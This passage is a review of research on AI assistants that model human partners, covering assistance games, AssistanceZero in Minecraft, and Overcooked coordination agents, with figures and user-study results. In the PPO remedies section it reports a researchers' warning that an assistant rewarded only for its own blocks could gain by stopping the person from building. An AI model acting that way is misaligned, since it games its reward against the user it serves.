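An assistant can also make use of people's ability to learn. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) describes a doctor who sees only the tests that an algorithm selects. The doctor gives the most informative test far too much weight, but would learn the right weight after using it once. If the algorithm selects all three available tests, the doctor's expected squared error is 0.2525 for the first patient and zero after that. If it leaves out the most informative test, the error is 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for every later one. Selecting all three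 therefore leads to a larger error at first but a lower total error by the third patient. An algorithm that assumed the doctor's understanding was fixed would never select the most informative test.

This example makes the algorithm's task easier by giving it both the truth and the doctor's beliefs. *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features* (2026) extends this line of work to related pieces of information, where the purpose of exploring is again to teach the person.

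### When the person cannot yet say what they want

A person who asks a chatbot for an essay with "a unique tone" may be unable to say which tone. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) simulates users in this situation. Each simulated user has a tree of wishes that runs from vague to specific, such as an animal, then a pet, then a cat, and can ask only for wishes they have already discovered. They discover a more specific wish when the assistant asks about it directly or shows them something that fits, and attempts that come close can also help. The assistant earns a point for each discovery and loses up to a point for a long reply.

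An earlier assistant, trained with simulated users who had complete but unstated goals, mostly asked clarifying questions. The new simulated users often could not answer, and with them the assistant scored 37.3 out of 100 for discovery in creative writing, slightly below the 38.2 of the model it started from. Another model scored 39.0 when prompted to help people discover what they want, and 45.2 after Kim and colleagues' training. The best way to help therefore depended on whether the simulated user already had an answer.

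The evidence from real users is weaker. Kim and colleagues had 75 people each write with one of three assistants. Of those who used the trained assistant, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% of those who used the untrained model. If the groups were equal in size, that is a difference of one person. However, participants reached high satisfaction sooner with the trained assistant.

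The simulated users never change their minds. This seems a mild simplification for sessions of about 15 minutes, since only 4 of the 75 real conversations contained a genuine reversal. A more serious simplification is that the simulated users' wishes exist before the conversation starts, so the assistant can uncover them but cannot create them. As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, a real person may begin with no direction at all, which gives the assistant more influence over what they end up wanting.

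### A person who acts to inform

Teaching causes a different kind of misreading. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that watches someone walk to a goal and has to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. A literal person takes any good route, so if grass is allowed, they use the grass and the pavement equally often. A pedagogic person chooses a route that informs the robot, so they always use the grass if it is allowed.

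Suppose the robot starts with a 50% belief that grass is allowed, and the person takes the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes a literal person, lowers that belief to one third. A pedagogic robot, which assumes the person is teaching, lowers it to zero. If the person was literal, the pedagogic robot has become certain on weak evidence.

Milli and Dragan asked which mistake is worse. Let H₀ be the literal person and R₀ the robot that is a best response to them. Let H₁ be a person who teaches R₀, and R₁ the best response to H₁. If U is the payoff that person and robot share, then:

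U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

Each inequality follows in one step. R₁ is the best response to a teacher, so it does at least as well with a teacher as R₀ does. By assumption, teaching R₀ works at least as well as acting literally with it. R₀ is the best response to a literal person, so it does at least as well with one as R₁ does. Therefore, an assistant that reads a teacher literally does at least as well as one that reads a literal person as a teacher.

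This does not settle which robot to build, because the designer chooses the robot and not the person. In the block-building example from Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, the next block fits both shapes if it goes at the side, but only the second if it goes on top. Suppose a quarter of people want the first shape, and the robot knows this. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong block loses 1, so person and robot can earn at most 2 with their next two blocks. The average scores are:

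| | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Literal person | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Person who teaches | 1.5 | 2 |

The literal robot always builds the second shape, which suits three quarters of people. The pedagogic robot treats any block at the side as a request for the first shape, so it builds the wrong shape for half of the literal people who want the second. The literal robot has the better worst case in general, and in this example it scores 1.5 against 1.25. But the pedagogic robot scores higher on average here when more than a third of people teach. The theorem therefore supports the literal robot as the cautious choice, but doesn't show that it is best for every population.

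### How real teachers behaved

Milli and Dragan tested the idea on recordings from *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026), a 2016 conference paper reposted in 2026. Sixty online participants crossed a grid with coloured tiles to reach a goal. Each of three colours could be safe or carry a 2-point penalty, giving eight possible patterns. Some participants only had to do the task. Others knew that another person would watch their route and use what it taught them on a different grid, and that this person's points would count towards the participant's bonus.

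The teachers revisited tiles an average of 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for the others. They often looped over safe tiles to show that they were safe. An ordinary inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes the person is not teaching, inferred the rewards more accurately from the teachers' routes than from the others'.

Milli and Dragan then had literal and pedagogic robots guess the pattern from each route. As the theory predicts, the literal robot did significantly better with teachers than the pedagogic robot did with literal people. More surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with teachers, though not significantly so. When simulated teachers followed the pedagogic model exactly, the pedagogic robot did better.

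One reason is that not everyone in the teaching group taught. The pedagogic model was a better fit than the literal model for only 70% of them. In a simulation with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by ten points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot was still more accurate, so the mixture explains only part of the result. Real teachers must also have departed from the model in ways that Milli and Dragan had not identified.

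Giving the robot a model that predicted the teachers better did not help either. Milli and Dragan show how this can happen with an example equivalent to nine journeys to two destinations. Three people go to A, two by route 1 and one by route 2. Six go to B, two by route 2 and four by route 3. One model matches these frequencies exactly, while another wrongly predicts that most people going to B take route 2. If the robot starts by treating A and B as equally likely and sees someone on route 2, the accurate model leaves it undecided. The inaccurate model favours B, which is right two times out of three. The inaccurate model does better only because its error offsets the wrong starting belief. With the correct starting belief, the accurate model would favour B just as strongly. Still, the example shows that a human model can predict people's actions well and yet lead an assistant to infer their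 goals poorly.

The experiment was small and used a single task. The teachers thought they were teaching a person and got no feedback, so they could not correct a misunderstanding. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that a pedagogic robot makes misunderstandings easier to correct because it responds more strongly to what people do. In the block example, this works for everyone only if people who want the second shape learn to place the block on top, but Lazarski and Fernández Fisac did not test whether real people would learn this.

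### The person's rule is still fixed

The learner in Chan and colleagues' model follows a fixed learning rule, so the best assistant is still the solution to a POMDP whose hidden state consists of the payout rates and the person's memory. Teaching is also a fixed policy over histories, because a teacher's actions depend on the robot's current beliefs, which depend on what has happened so far.

The same applies if the assistant has to work out what kind of person it is helping. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022) simulates an assistant that gives advice while it infers both the person's goal and their biases. In the assistant's model, the person thinks of an action, then switches to the advised one with a probability that depends on how much better it seems. The assistant assumes that the person's biases stay the same.

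These models describe people more fully, but the rule each simulated person follows never changes. A robot paired with a person who follows win-stay-lose-shift may use their suggestion only as a report of the last payout and then pull another arm. The person keeps making suggestions in the same way, however often the robot overrules them. The pedagogic person also keeps teaching as if the robot were literal, even when it is pedagogic.

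## How did an assistant trained on a fixed human model do with real Minecraft players?

Laidlaw and colleagues planned to give their finished Minecraft assistant to real players, so their human model, unlike the simulated learners and teachers described so far, had to resemble those players.

Each of the 1,100 locations in the game's small world holds one of ten block types, counting air. A player has more than 20,000 possible actions, though most are unavailable at any moment because players have a limited reach. The plans are scaled-down versions of houses from an earlier study, in which people built any house they liked. Laidlaw and colleagues kept some of the houses out of training and tested only on those.

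The points for correct and wrong blocks come from the edit distance d(s, θ), the smallest number of place and break actions that would turn the current arrangement s into the plan θ. If the players' actions change the arrangement from s to s′, the reward is:

R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ)

Without discounting, these rewards add up over an episode to the total distance covered, regardless of who covered it, so they include no direct credit for saving the person work. Helping earns more reward because two builders get further in the available time, and because the discount factor of 0.95 favours early progress. Laidlaw and colleagues measured the work saved separately by counting how many blocks the person placed or broke.

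### Why trial and error alone failed

PPO, the standard algorithm that failed in this game, easily learns to build a house when it has access to the plan, but struggles when the plan is hidden. An untrained assistant places blocks more or less at random, and most of them are wrong. Each mistake carries a one-point penalty and doing nothing carries none, so training pushes the assistant towards inaction long before it has learned to infer plans.

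Laidlaw and colleagues tried several remedies. They rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, which removed the noise from the human model's actions, and they added a training signal for choosing the right type of block. The best of 21 versions built 7.2% of the house and reduced the human model's actions from 200 to 191. The worst scored −14.4%, meaning it did more damage than building. Rewarding only the assistant's own blocks also changes the problem. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant could gain by preventing the person from placing blocks and then placing them itself.

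### Predicting the plan, then searching

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates working out the person's plan from deciding how to act on it. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go using Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates sequences of moves and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. This works in chess because the rules determine the position after each move and who has won at the end. In the building task, the person's next action is unknown, and so is the value of a block, which depends on the hidden plan.

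AssistanceZero fills both gaps with predictions. Its neural network reads the history of the episode and produces four outputs:

- a probability for each action the assistant could take;
- an estimate of the total reward still to come;
- for every location, a probability for each block type the plan might have there;
- a probability for each action the person might take next.

The search starts from the current history h and picks the assistant action aᴿ with the highest value of:

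Q(h, aᴿ) + c · π(aᴿ | h) · √(Σ N(h, b)) / (1 + N(h, aᴿ)), summing over all assistant actions b

Q is the average result of the simulations that took the action, N is the number of those simulations, and π is the network's initial probability for the action. The second term is large for actions with a high initial probability but few simulations, and it shrinks as N grows. The constant c sets the weight of this term.

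Next, the search draws a human action from the predicted probabilities and works out the new history h′. It estimates the reward by averaging over plans:

R̂(h, aᴴ, aᴿ) = Σ R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) · p(θ | h′), summing over all plans θ

A single block affects only one location, so only the prediction for that location matters. The assistant doesn't have to add up more than 10⁴⁰⁰ terms, which no computer could do. Suppose the network gives a location an 80% chance of being stone in the plan and a 20% chance of being empty. Placing stone there earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points on average. If the chances are 45% and 55%, placing stone loses 0.1 points on average, and the assistant does better to wait for more evidence.

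When the search reaches a new history, it uses the network's estimate of future reward and passes the result back up the tree. The assistant runs 100 of these simulations per decision during training and favours the actions the search tried most often.

After a batch of play with the human model, the program updates the network, moving the action probabilities towards the choices the search made and the reward estimate towards the rewards that followed. It also corrects the network's predictions of the plan and of the human model's actions, using the true plan and the actions the model took. The predicted plans tended to drift towards whichever houses had come up most recently, so Laidlaw and colleagues added a penalty for departing from earlier predictions.

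The AssistanceZero assistant built 27% of the house when paired with the same human model that PPO had failed to help. The human model's actions fell from 200 to 158, and the finished share of the house rose from 71% to 80%. Switching off the search after training did not change these results, so the benefit of the search came from training the network. The assistant also needed memory, since a version without it built nothing useful in a smaller test.

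The finished assistant still depends on the fixed human model, because its network learned to predict human actions from that model and its weights stay the same when a real person takes over. Since the predictions depend on the history, the assistant can still adjust to a slow or careless builder within an episode, provided that the human model sometimes behaved that way in training.

### Eight human models

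Two of the eight human models learned to build houses alone by seeking reward. One of them, trained with PPO, approximates a noisily rational person, also called Boltzmann-rational. This common model assumes that people usually choose good actions and that costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones:

π(a | s, θ) = exp(β · Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, b; θ)), summing over all actions b

Here Q is the reward a person can expect after an action, and β measures how reliably they pick the action with the higher Q. If one action is worth 1 point and the only alternative is worth 0, a person with β = 2 picks the better one 88% of the time, while a person with β = 0 chooses at random. The other reward-seeking model used AlphaZero.

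Laidlaw and colleagues used behaviour cloning to train three more models: one on nine episodes of people building alone, one on nine of people building with an experienced player, and one on all 18.

The last three combined each cloned model with planning, using an existing method called piKL. It runs a tree search like the one above, but with the cloned model's predictions in place of π. This roughly models a person who seeks reward but is penalized for acting unlike the people in the recordings. Raising c makes the model act more like those people and seek reward less. At c = 50, the model trained on all the recordings predicted people best but finished only 65% of a house in ten minutes, compared with 80% for real people. At c = 10, it finished 82% but predicted people worse. Laidlaw and colleagues chose c = 30, at which it finished 75%.

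Prediction error here is cross entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the action a person took. A lower value means better predictions.

| Human model | Error on solo play | Error on assisted play | House finished after 5 min | After 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking (PPO) | 12.23 | 12.24 | 96% | 100% |
| Reward-seeking (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 6.52 | 97% | 100% |
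| Cloned from solo play | 2.11 | 2.15 | 13% | 58% |
| Cloned from assisted play | 2.13 | 2.06 | 18% | 71% |
| Cloned from both | 1.89 | 1.99 | 17% | 71% |
| piKL, solo play | 2.18 | 2.37 | 40% | 82% |
| piKL, assisted play | 2.25 | 2.29 | 42% | 92% |
| piKL, both | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | – | 42% | 95% |

If the logarithms are natural ones, as is usual in this field, an error of 1.89 means that the model typically gave about 15% probability to the action the person took, which is good for a game with so many actions. The PPO model's error of 12.23 corresponds to a probability of about one in 200,000, which is worse than picking at random from all the actions. This is probably because a correct block earns a point whatever the order of building, so the PPO model can learn its own order and give almost no probability to the one people use.

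Laidlaw and colleagues attribute the cloned models' slow building to compounding errors. A small mistake puts the model in a situation unlike those in the recordings, which makes its next prediction worse. Planning largely corrects this but slightly increases prediction error.

The piKL models also plan as if the other player will do nothing. A real builder who has watched the assistant finish one roof may adapt by starting the next roof and leaving the rest to the assistant. A piKL model's planning never includes such help, so the model can act as if it expected help only to the extent that it learned to from recordings of assisted play.

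### Did having a helper change how people built?

The recordings allow a rough check of whether having a helper greatly changed people's choices. If it did, a model cloned from solo play should predict assisted play poorly. That model did only slightly worse than the one cloned from assisted play, with an error of 2.15 against 2.06, so it gave people's actions about 9% less probability (roughly 11.6% compared with 12.7%). On solo play, the model cloned from solo play was ahead by only about 2%.

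The amount of data mattered more. When Laidlaw and colleagues added the assisted episodes to the solo ones, the model's error in predicting solo play fell from 2.11 to 1.89, and the probability it gave to people's actions rose by about 25%.

This suggests that a first encounter with a helper changes people's step-by-step choices only a little, but the evidence is weak. Each model learned from only nine episodes, and the paper doesn't report how uncertain these error figures are. The average also covers every action, including each step a player walks, so it would hardly change if people acted differently only at a few important moments, such as when they left a roof to the helper. Finally, the helper in the recordings was a human player rather than the AI assistant.

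### Every assistant with every human model

Laidlaw and colleagues trained one assistant with each of eight human models, then tested each assistant with all eight, for 100 episodes per pairing. The model used in testing stands in for the real user. The table gives the number of blocks this simulated user placed or broke, first as the median over all eight test models and then with the piKL model based on all the recordings.

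| Human model used in training | Median over all eight test partners | With the piKL model (both) | Saving with that model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 241 | 250 | – |
| Reward-seeking (PPO) | 227 | 230 | 8% |
| Reward-seeking (AlphaZero) | 212 | 215 | 14% |
| Cloned from solo play | 204 | 208 | 17% |
| Cloned from assisted play | 190 | 204 | 18% |
| Cloned from both | 201 | 204 | 18% |
| piKL, solo play | 181 | 192 | 23% |
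| piKL, assisted play | 176 | 187 | 25% |
| piKL, both | 182 | 183 | 27% |

If real builders behaved exactly like that piKL model, training with the noisily rational model instead would have cut the saving from 27% to 8%. This drop reflects model error and not adaptation, since every test partner is a frozen program. However, the test favours the piKL-trained assistants, because three of the eight test partners use piKL and another three are the cloned models on which those three are based.

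Assistants trained on recordings of assisted play left players with somewhat less work than those trained on solo play, with medians of 190 against 204 for cloning and 176 against 181 for piKL. However, about two percentage points less of the house was finished. Each human model was built from so few recordings that this is weak evidence that the kind of recording matters.

The simulated person can also be too good at building for an assistant to help much. Working alone, the PPO human model finished 96% of a house in five minutes, placing or breaking 389 blocks. It placed or broke more blocks with every assistant, and 537 with one of them, although the houses were almost complete with or without help. The model left little for an assistant to do, and it probably had to undo some of what the assistant did.

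For the rest of their work, Laidlaw and colleagues used the assistant trained with the piKL model based on all the recordings. This human model predicted people well and built at nearly their speed. In a larger test, the human model placed or broke 245 blocks when building alone and 179 with the assistant, or 27% fewer. The assistant built about 26% of the house, and the share of the house completed rose from 90% to 93%.

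Laidlaw and colleagues compared this assistant with two that had learned by imitation. The first had learned to predict a builder's next action without seeing the plan, and it acted only when it was confident, much like code-completion software. It reduced the human model's actions to 240. The second was the first one, trained further to imitate the experienced player in the recordings. It reduced the actions only to 241 and built about 3% of the house, even after a search over 540 combinations of training settings.

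### Sixteen people and one house each

*Scalably Solving Assistance Games*, an earlier workshop version of the work, reported that the assistant helped simulated humans. For the 2025 paper, Laidlaw and colleagues also recruited 16 people and gave each a different house from the test set. Participants saw their house in the game as a transparent blueprint, which their helpers could not see.

Each participant built the same house five times. Participants first built it alone for practice. They then built it once more alone, once with the AssistanceZero assistant, once with the assistant that imitated the experienced player, and once with a human expert. They knew nothing about the helper they were building with, not even whether the three helpers differed.

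People get faster at building the same house with practice, regardless of who is helping. If everyone had used the AssistanceZero assistant last, the benefit of practice would have looked like the benefit of its help. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore used a Latin square, in which each condition appears equally often in each position. Each condition came first for four of the 16 participants, second for another four, and so on, so the gains from practice were spread evenly across conditions.

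Participants rated helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. The AssistanceZero assistant averaged 3.1 (90% confidence interval ±0.4), the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 (±0.3), and the human expert 4.0 (±0.5). AssistanceZero's average was about 60% of the way from the imitation-trained assistant's to the expert's. The expert was a single experienced player, so another expert might have scored differently.

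Laidlaw and colleagues also divided the number of blocks each participant placed or broke with a helper by the number they placed or broke alone. Participants placed or broke significantly fewer blocks with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone (p < 0.05). The test was one-sided, so it counted only a reduction as evidence and was easier to pass than the usual two-sided test. The paper shows the size of the reduction only as a bar on a chart, so it can't be compared exactly with the 27% in simulation. The two measures also differ, because the participants' count ran until the house was complete, while simulated episodes could end after 1,500 steps with the house unfinished.

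In their comments, participants said the imitation-trained assistant was no help at all. They were impressed by how the AssistanceZero assistant learned from corrections. In one case, it built the stone walls one block too high. The participant broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant then helped remove the others. It also dug out foundations after a participant outlined them, and continued roofs that a participant started.

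The assistant learned these behaviours without anyone programming them. In training, a simulated builder broke a block mostly when the block was wrong, because breaking it then earned a point. Real builders evidently do much the same, so the inference the assistant learned from the simulated builder also worked with them.

### What the study shows about transfer

The result is good evidence that an assistant trained with a fixed human model can be useful to real people when they first use it. The human model drew on recordings of only five people, while the study had 16 participants and used houses that were new to the assistant. The AssistanceZero assistant was also more helpful than the imitation-trained one both in simulation and with real players.

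The study does not show how much the choice of human model mattered with real players, because they tried only one of the eight AssistanceZero assistants. The cross-test suggests that the assistant trained with the noisily rational model might have done much worse with them. The comparison with the imitation-trained assistant doesn't show the effect of the human model either, because the two assistants were trained by different methods. A direct test would give participants two assistants that differed only in their human model.

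The study also offered little opportunity to observe adaptation, because each participant built one house with the AssistanceZero assistant. It therefore measured something close to J(h₀, R), the return with people who have not yet adapted. Participants may have begun to adapt while building that house. Someone who saw the assistant remove a row of blocks after a single correction could start breaking one block and waiting for the assistant to do the rest, and the effort saved would then grow with experience. But someone who came to trust the assistant might also check its walls less carefully. The study could not have detected either change over time.

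Comparing the four participants who met the assistant first with the four who met it last would not show whether people adapted to it, because the second group had also built the house three more times and had already met both other helpers. The groups are also too small. If their ratings varied as much as those of all 16 participants, each group's average would be uncertain by about a point on the five-point scale. To measure adaptation, researchers would need people to build many new houses with the same assistant, then compare the early houses with the later ones.

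Training also gave the assistant little incentive to help people adapt. With a discount factor of 0.95, a reward 100 steps away is worth 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, of an immediate one, and an episode can last 1,500 steps. If the assistant had given up a few points to show the builder a better division of labour, most of the later benefit would have counted for almost nothing, even if the human model had been able to learn from it.

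### Retraining on each player, and moving to language

*Introducing BlockAssist*, an announcement from the computing network company Gensyn, describes a public version of the game with an assistant based on AssistanceZero. Instead of keeping the assistant fixed, the system retrains it after each game on a recording of that game. The assistant can therefore adapt as a player's habits change, although each update uses recordings of how the player behaved with an earlier version. The announcement includes no measurements of whether players benefit.

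Laidlaw and colleagues also outlined how the method could train language models. Chat messages would replace blocks, and a written description of a task would replace the hidden plan. One language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end of the conversation whether the assistant had completed the task. For a coding assistant, the hidden goal could be a set of tests that the program must pass. If the user cannot see some of the tests, the assistant has a reason to look for bugs the user would miss.

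*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) carries out part of this outline. It adapts assistance games to language-model agents that can ask the user questions. Like the Minecraft work, it fixes a user policy and treats the rest as a POMDP. The assistant plans with one simulated user and is deliberately tested with a different one, so that its model of its partner is never perfect. The test leaves out adaptation by the user, because the second simulated user is also a fixed program.

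*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) had real people play the assistant rather than the user. Fifty participants each questioned a simulated shopper for up to 15 turns, then ranked 15 products by how well they matched what the shopper wanted. Their first choice was right in 48% of sessions, compared with about 7% for random guessing. These results give a human baseline for judging assistants, but they cannot show whether real shoppers would have answered as the simulated one did.

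## Do game agents trained with simulated partners work with people?

The Minecraft study left open how much the choice of training partner matters when an agent works with real people. Researchers have compared training partners more directly in two simpler games, the cooking game Overcooked and the card game Hanabi. In both, the players know they share the goal of a high score, and the difficulty is in working together.

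### Why practising with a copy fails

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a research version of Overcooked in which two cooks share a small kitchen laid out on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it, which earns the pair 20 points. Later studies mostly use the same five kitchens:

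- In Cramped Room, there is so little space that the cooks easily collide.
- In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook has a separate room and can make soup alone, but each is better placed for a different part of the job.
- In Coordination Ring, the cooks share a narrow loop and block each other unless they walk the same way round.
- In Forced Coordination, one cook has the ingredients and dishes, and the other has the pots and the delivery counter.
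- In Counter Circuit, the cooks can carry onions around a long loop, but it is faster to pass them across the counter.

The simplest way to train an agent for such a game is self-play, in which it practises with a copy of itself. In Coordination Ring, walking clockwise works as well as walking anticlockwise. Early in training, the two copies may happen to walk clockwise together slightly more often. They deliver more soup when they walk the same way, so training strengthens the habit. Eventually neither copy ever walks anticlockwise, and the agent gets no practice with a partner who does. Another training run may settle on anticlockwise by chance.

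Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, measured the cost. They trained ten self-play agents separately, then paired each one with a copy of itself and with the other nine. These are the average points per episode:

| Kitchen | With a copy of itself | With a separately trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 500 | 499 |
| Cramped Room | 253 | 187 |
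| Coordination Ring | 287 | 41 |
| Counter Circuit | 158 | 32 |
| Forced Coordination | 200 | 10 |

The agents lost almost nothing where each could cook alone, and 95% of their score where neither could deliver a soup without the other.

Self-play has produced superhuman Go players, but it can fail in cooperative games because partners make mistakes. Carroll and colleagues point out that an opponent's mistake can only help the agent, while a partner's mistake hurts both players, most of all when the agent was relying on perfect play. In their example, an agent makes a move that would earn 8 points if its partner gave the best reply, but the partner does something else and the pair gets 1 point, the worst possible result.

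### One partner cloned from human play

Carroll and colleagues addressed this by training the agent with a fixed human model. They recorded pairs of people playing, kept 12 to 17 recordings for each kitchen, and split them in half. They used behaviour cloning on one half to make the training partner and on the other to make a human proxy, a model that stands in for a person during testing. Both clones sometimes got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into the other cook, so the researchers made them take a random action after three steps in the same place.

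The clone-trained agent did far better with the human proxy than agents trained by self-play did. The researchers then recruited 60 people and paired each with one type of agent in all five kitchens. The clone-trained agent scored significantly higher than the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and than an agent from a small group that had trained together (p < 0.01). It outscored the other two agents in three kitchens and did about as well as the better of them in the remaining two. In some cases it did better with a person than two people did together.

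The clone-trained agent's lead over the self-play agents was smaller with people than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues suggest this is because people adapted. In Cramped Room, the self-play agents always took the same route to deliver a soup, even when a person was standing in the way. Participants noticed this and kept clear. The proxy could not adapt like this, so the simulation understated how well the self-play agents would do with people. The clone-trained agent benefited less from people's adapting because they had less to work around. It also could not learn to take advantage of a partner who adapts, since its training partner did not.

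The experiment also shows how much harm an inaccurate human model can do, even when it is similar to the partner the agent is tested with. The researchers built a planning agent that computed its actions from the training clone. When they paired it with the proxy, which was built from the other half of the same recordings, the two sometimes got stuck in endless loops. The same planner did well when it planned with the proxy's own policy.

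The clone behaved more randomly than a self-play agent, so it may have helped by putting the trained agent into a wider range of situations rather than by resembling people. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely but could not rule it out.

### A varied population and no human data

Two years later, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, showed that variety alone could go a long way. Their method, fictitious co-play, has two stages:

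1. Train 32 self-play agents separately, so that they settle on different conventions. Save each one at three points: before any training, when it reaches half its final score, and at the end. This gives 96 partners, from beginners to experts.
2. Freeze all the partners and train a new agent with them, drawing a partner at random for each episode.

The trained agent has a memory, so it can use what a partner has done so far to decide how to respond. Strouse and colleagues say the agent must learn to adapt to its partners because they are frozen and cannot adapt to it.

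The differences in skill among the training partners mattered most. With a human proxy, the agent and its partner delivered 10.6 soups per episode, but only 4.7 when the agent had trained only with the finished experts. With an untrained partner, the same change lowered deliveries from 8.6 to 1.0. Reducing the number of self-play agents from 32 to 4 lowered deliveries with the proxy only to 8.4, and raising the number to 128 added almost nothing.

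Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people play 20 one-minute episodes each, with the kitchens and agents in random order. People delivered significantly more soup with the co-play agent than with a self-play agent, a clone-trained agent or an agent from a group that had trained together (p < 0.001 in each case). They also preferred it to all three, although the preference over the clone-trained agent was only just significant (p = 0.047). Removing the less skilled partners from training made the agent significantly worse with people too.

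This result favours the explanation that Carroll and colleagues had doubted, since none of the 96 partners had learned from human play. But it does not show that human data is useless, because the clone in this comparison had learned from only half of five recordings per kitchen, less than Carroll and colleagues had used. Untrained agents may also resemble people in an important way, since they mostly stand about or wander, and participants spent most of their time standing still. An agent trained only with experts has never encountered a partner that stands still so much.

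### Other ways to make partners differ

Collecting 96 partners does not guarantee that they play in 96 different ways, so later methods try to produce variety more deliberately.

*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024), by Liang, Chen and colleagues, generates simulated partners from recordings of play. One neural network compresses the recordings into a short list of numbers that describes how a partner behaves, and a second network turns such a list back into a policy. Sampling new lists can produce partners that appear in none of the recordings, including some that fall between two recorded styles.

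Another method takes less compute because it needs no separate partners. The agent practises with a copy of itself that mixes in random actions, with a weight of 30% in Kang and colleagues' version, and the agent learns to predict its partner's next action.

Kang and colleagues' own method, state blocking, gives the partner a reason to find another way of doing the job. It picks a situation s̃, such as standing on a particular square, and subtracts a penalty α from the partner's reward for getting into it:

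partner's reward = R(s, a, s′) − α if s′ = s̃, and R(s, a, s′) otherwise

In practice, the penalty grows gradually as the partner gets closer to s̃. A partner that must avoid the shortest route learns a different one, and changing s̃ produces a new style. The partner would be useless if the program blocked the only place to pick up a dish, so as training goes on, the program increasingly avoids choosing situations that would greatly reduce the score if blocked. The main agent earns the ordinary reward and practises with both these partners and copies of itself.

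Another approach is to vary the kitchen. In cross-environment cooperation, which Jha, Carvalho and colleagues introduced in 2025, an agent practises only with copies of itself, but in many computer-generated kitchens. A rule like "always walk clockwise" fails in a kitchen without a loop, so the agent has to learn more general rules, such as keeping out of its partner's way, which also work with new partners. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) also varies the kitchens, and studies how to choose which ones to train in. It measured progress with a human proxy.

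However, copies can still form conventions when their surroundings vary. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a small game in which two players earn a reward only when both stand on the same one of two goals. The cross-environment agent did well when the goals moved to new places, but worse with an unfamiliar partner. When both the partner and the goal positions were new, it scored about half as much as an agent trained with varied partners and goal positions.

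### What happened with people in 2026

Zhang and colleagues' agent combines the two kinds of variety. It trains in generated kitchens with frozen partners at three skill levels, and it also learns to predict the next state of the kitchen, which requires predicting what its partner will do. The researchers assigned each of 73 participants to either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit, where they played one 200-step episode with each of six agents in random order. The new agent scored significantly higher than the other five, even though four of them had trained in the test kitchens and it had never seen them. Participants also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating.

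The agent adapted to its partner within an episode. When it held an onion in Coordination Ring, with two onions in the upper pot and one in the nearer pot, it tended to use the nearer pot if its partner was fully trained, leaving the partner to fill the other. If the partner was poorly trained, the agent more often walked to the upper pot, so that at least one soup would start cooking. Zhang and colleagues could also estimate the partner's skill from the agent's internal state. When the agent played with people, this estimate loosely matched how much experience they said they had.

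Kang and colleagues tested seven methods with 40 people. Each participant played one 60-second episode with every method in every kitchen, 35 in all, without knowing which method each agent used. State blocking came first in all five kitchens, with the fewest collisions per delivery and the highest ratings for coordination. Agents generally scored lower with people than with other AI agents, which Kang and colleagues attribute to participants' varying experience with the game.

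Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, split the agent into two levels. A manager picks one of five or six "skills" based on the partner's behavior, and a lower level turns that skill into individual moves. Without further guidance, the skills tend to become nearly identical, so the researchers gave the lower level a bonus for acting differently under each one. The bonus depends on how far the lower level's action probabilities under a skill are from their average over all skills. The agent trained with 16 self-play partners of varying style and ability.

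A study of 24 people compared the new agent with an earlier two-level agent. Each person spent about 20 minutes with each agent. The new agent scored higher in every kitchen. The gains are 22% to 47% according to the paper's text, but 30% to 75% when calculated from the average scores in its table. For example, the average rose from 80 to 118 in Cramped Room and from 20 to 35 in Forced Coordination. The paper gives no measure of uncertainty for these averages.

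### Do human proxies rank agents as people do?

In all five Overcooked studies, the agent that did best with the human proxy also did best with people. This is encouraging for developers who cannot run a user study for every version of an agent. But the best agent was always the researchers' own new method, usually by a clear margin, so predicting the winner was an easy test of the proxy. A harder test would be to check whether the other methods also rank in the same order with the proxy as with people.

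Carroll and colleagues' proxy put the agents in broadly the right order but exaggerated the gaps between them. Zhang and colleagues show the individual agents' scores only in bar charts, and Kang and colleagues do the same for their proxy. Kang and colleagues do give figures for each method's average score when two separately trained agents of the same kind play together, and for the average number of soups delivered per episode with human partners.

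| Training partners | Points with another agent of the same kind | Soups delivered with people |
|---|---|---|
| State blocking | 279 | 2.9 |
| Population at several skill levels | 224 | 1.4 |
| Copies of itself | 154 | 1.2 |
| Generated partners | 153 | 1.4 |
| Copies with some random actions | 126 | 2.6 |
| Population rewarded for variety | 108 | 2.1 |

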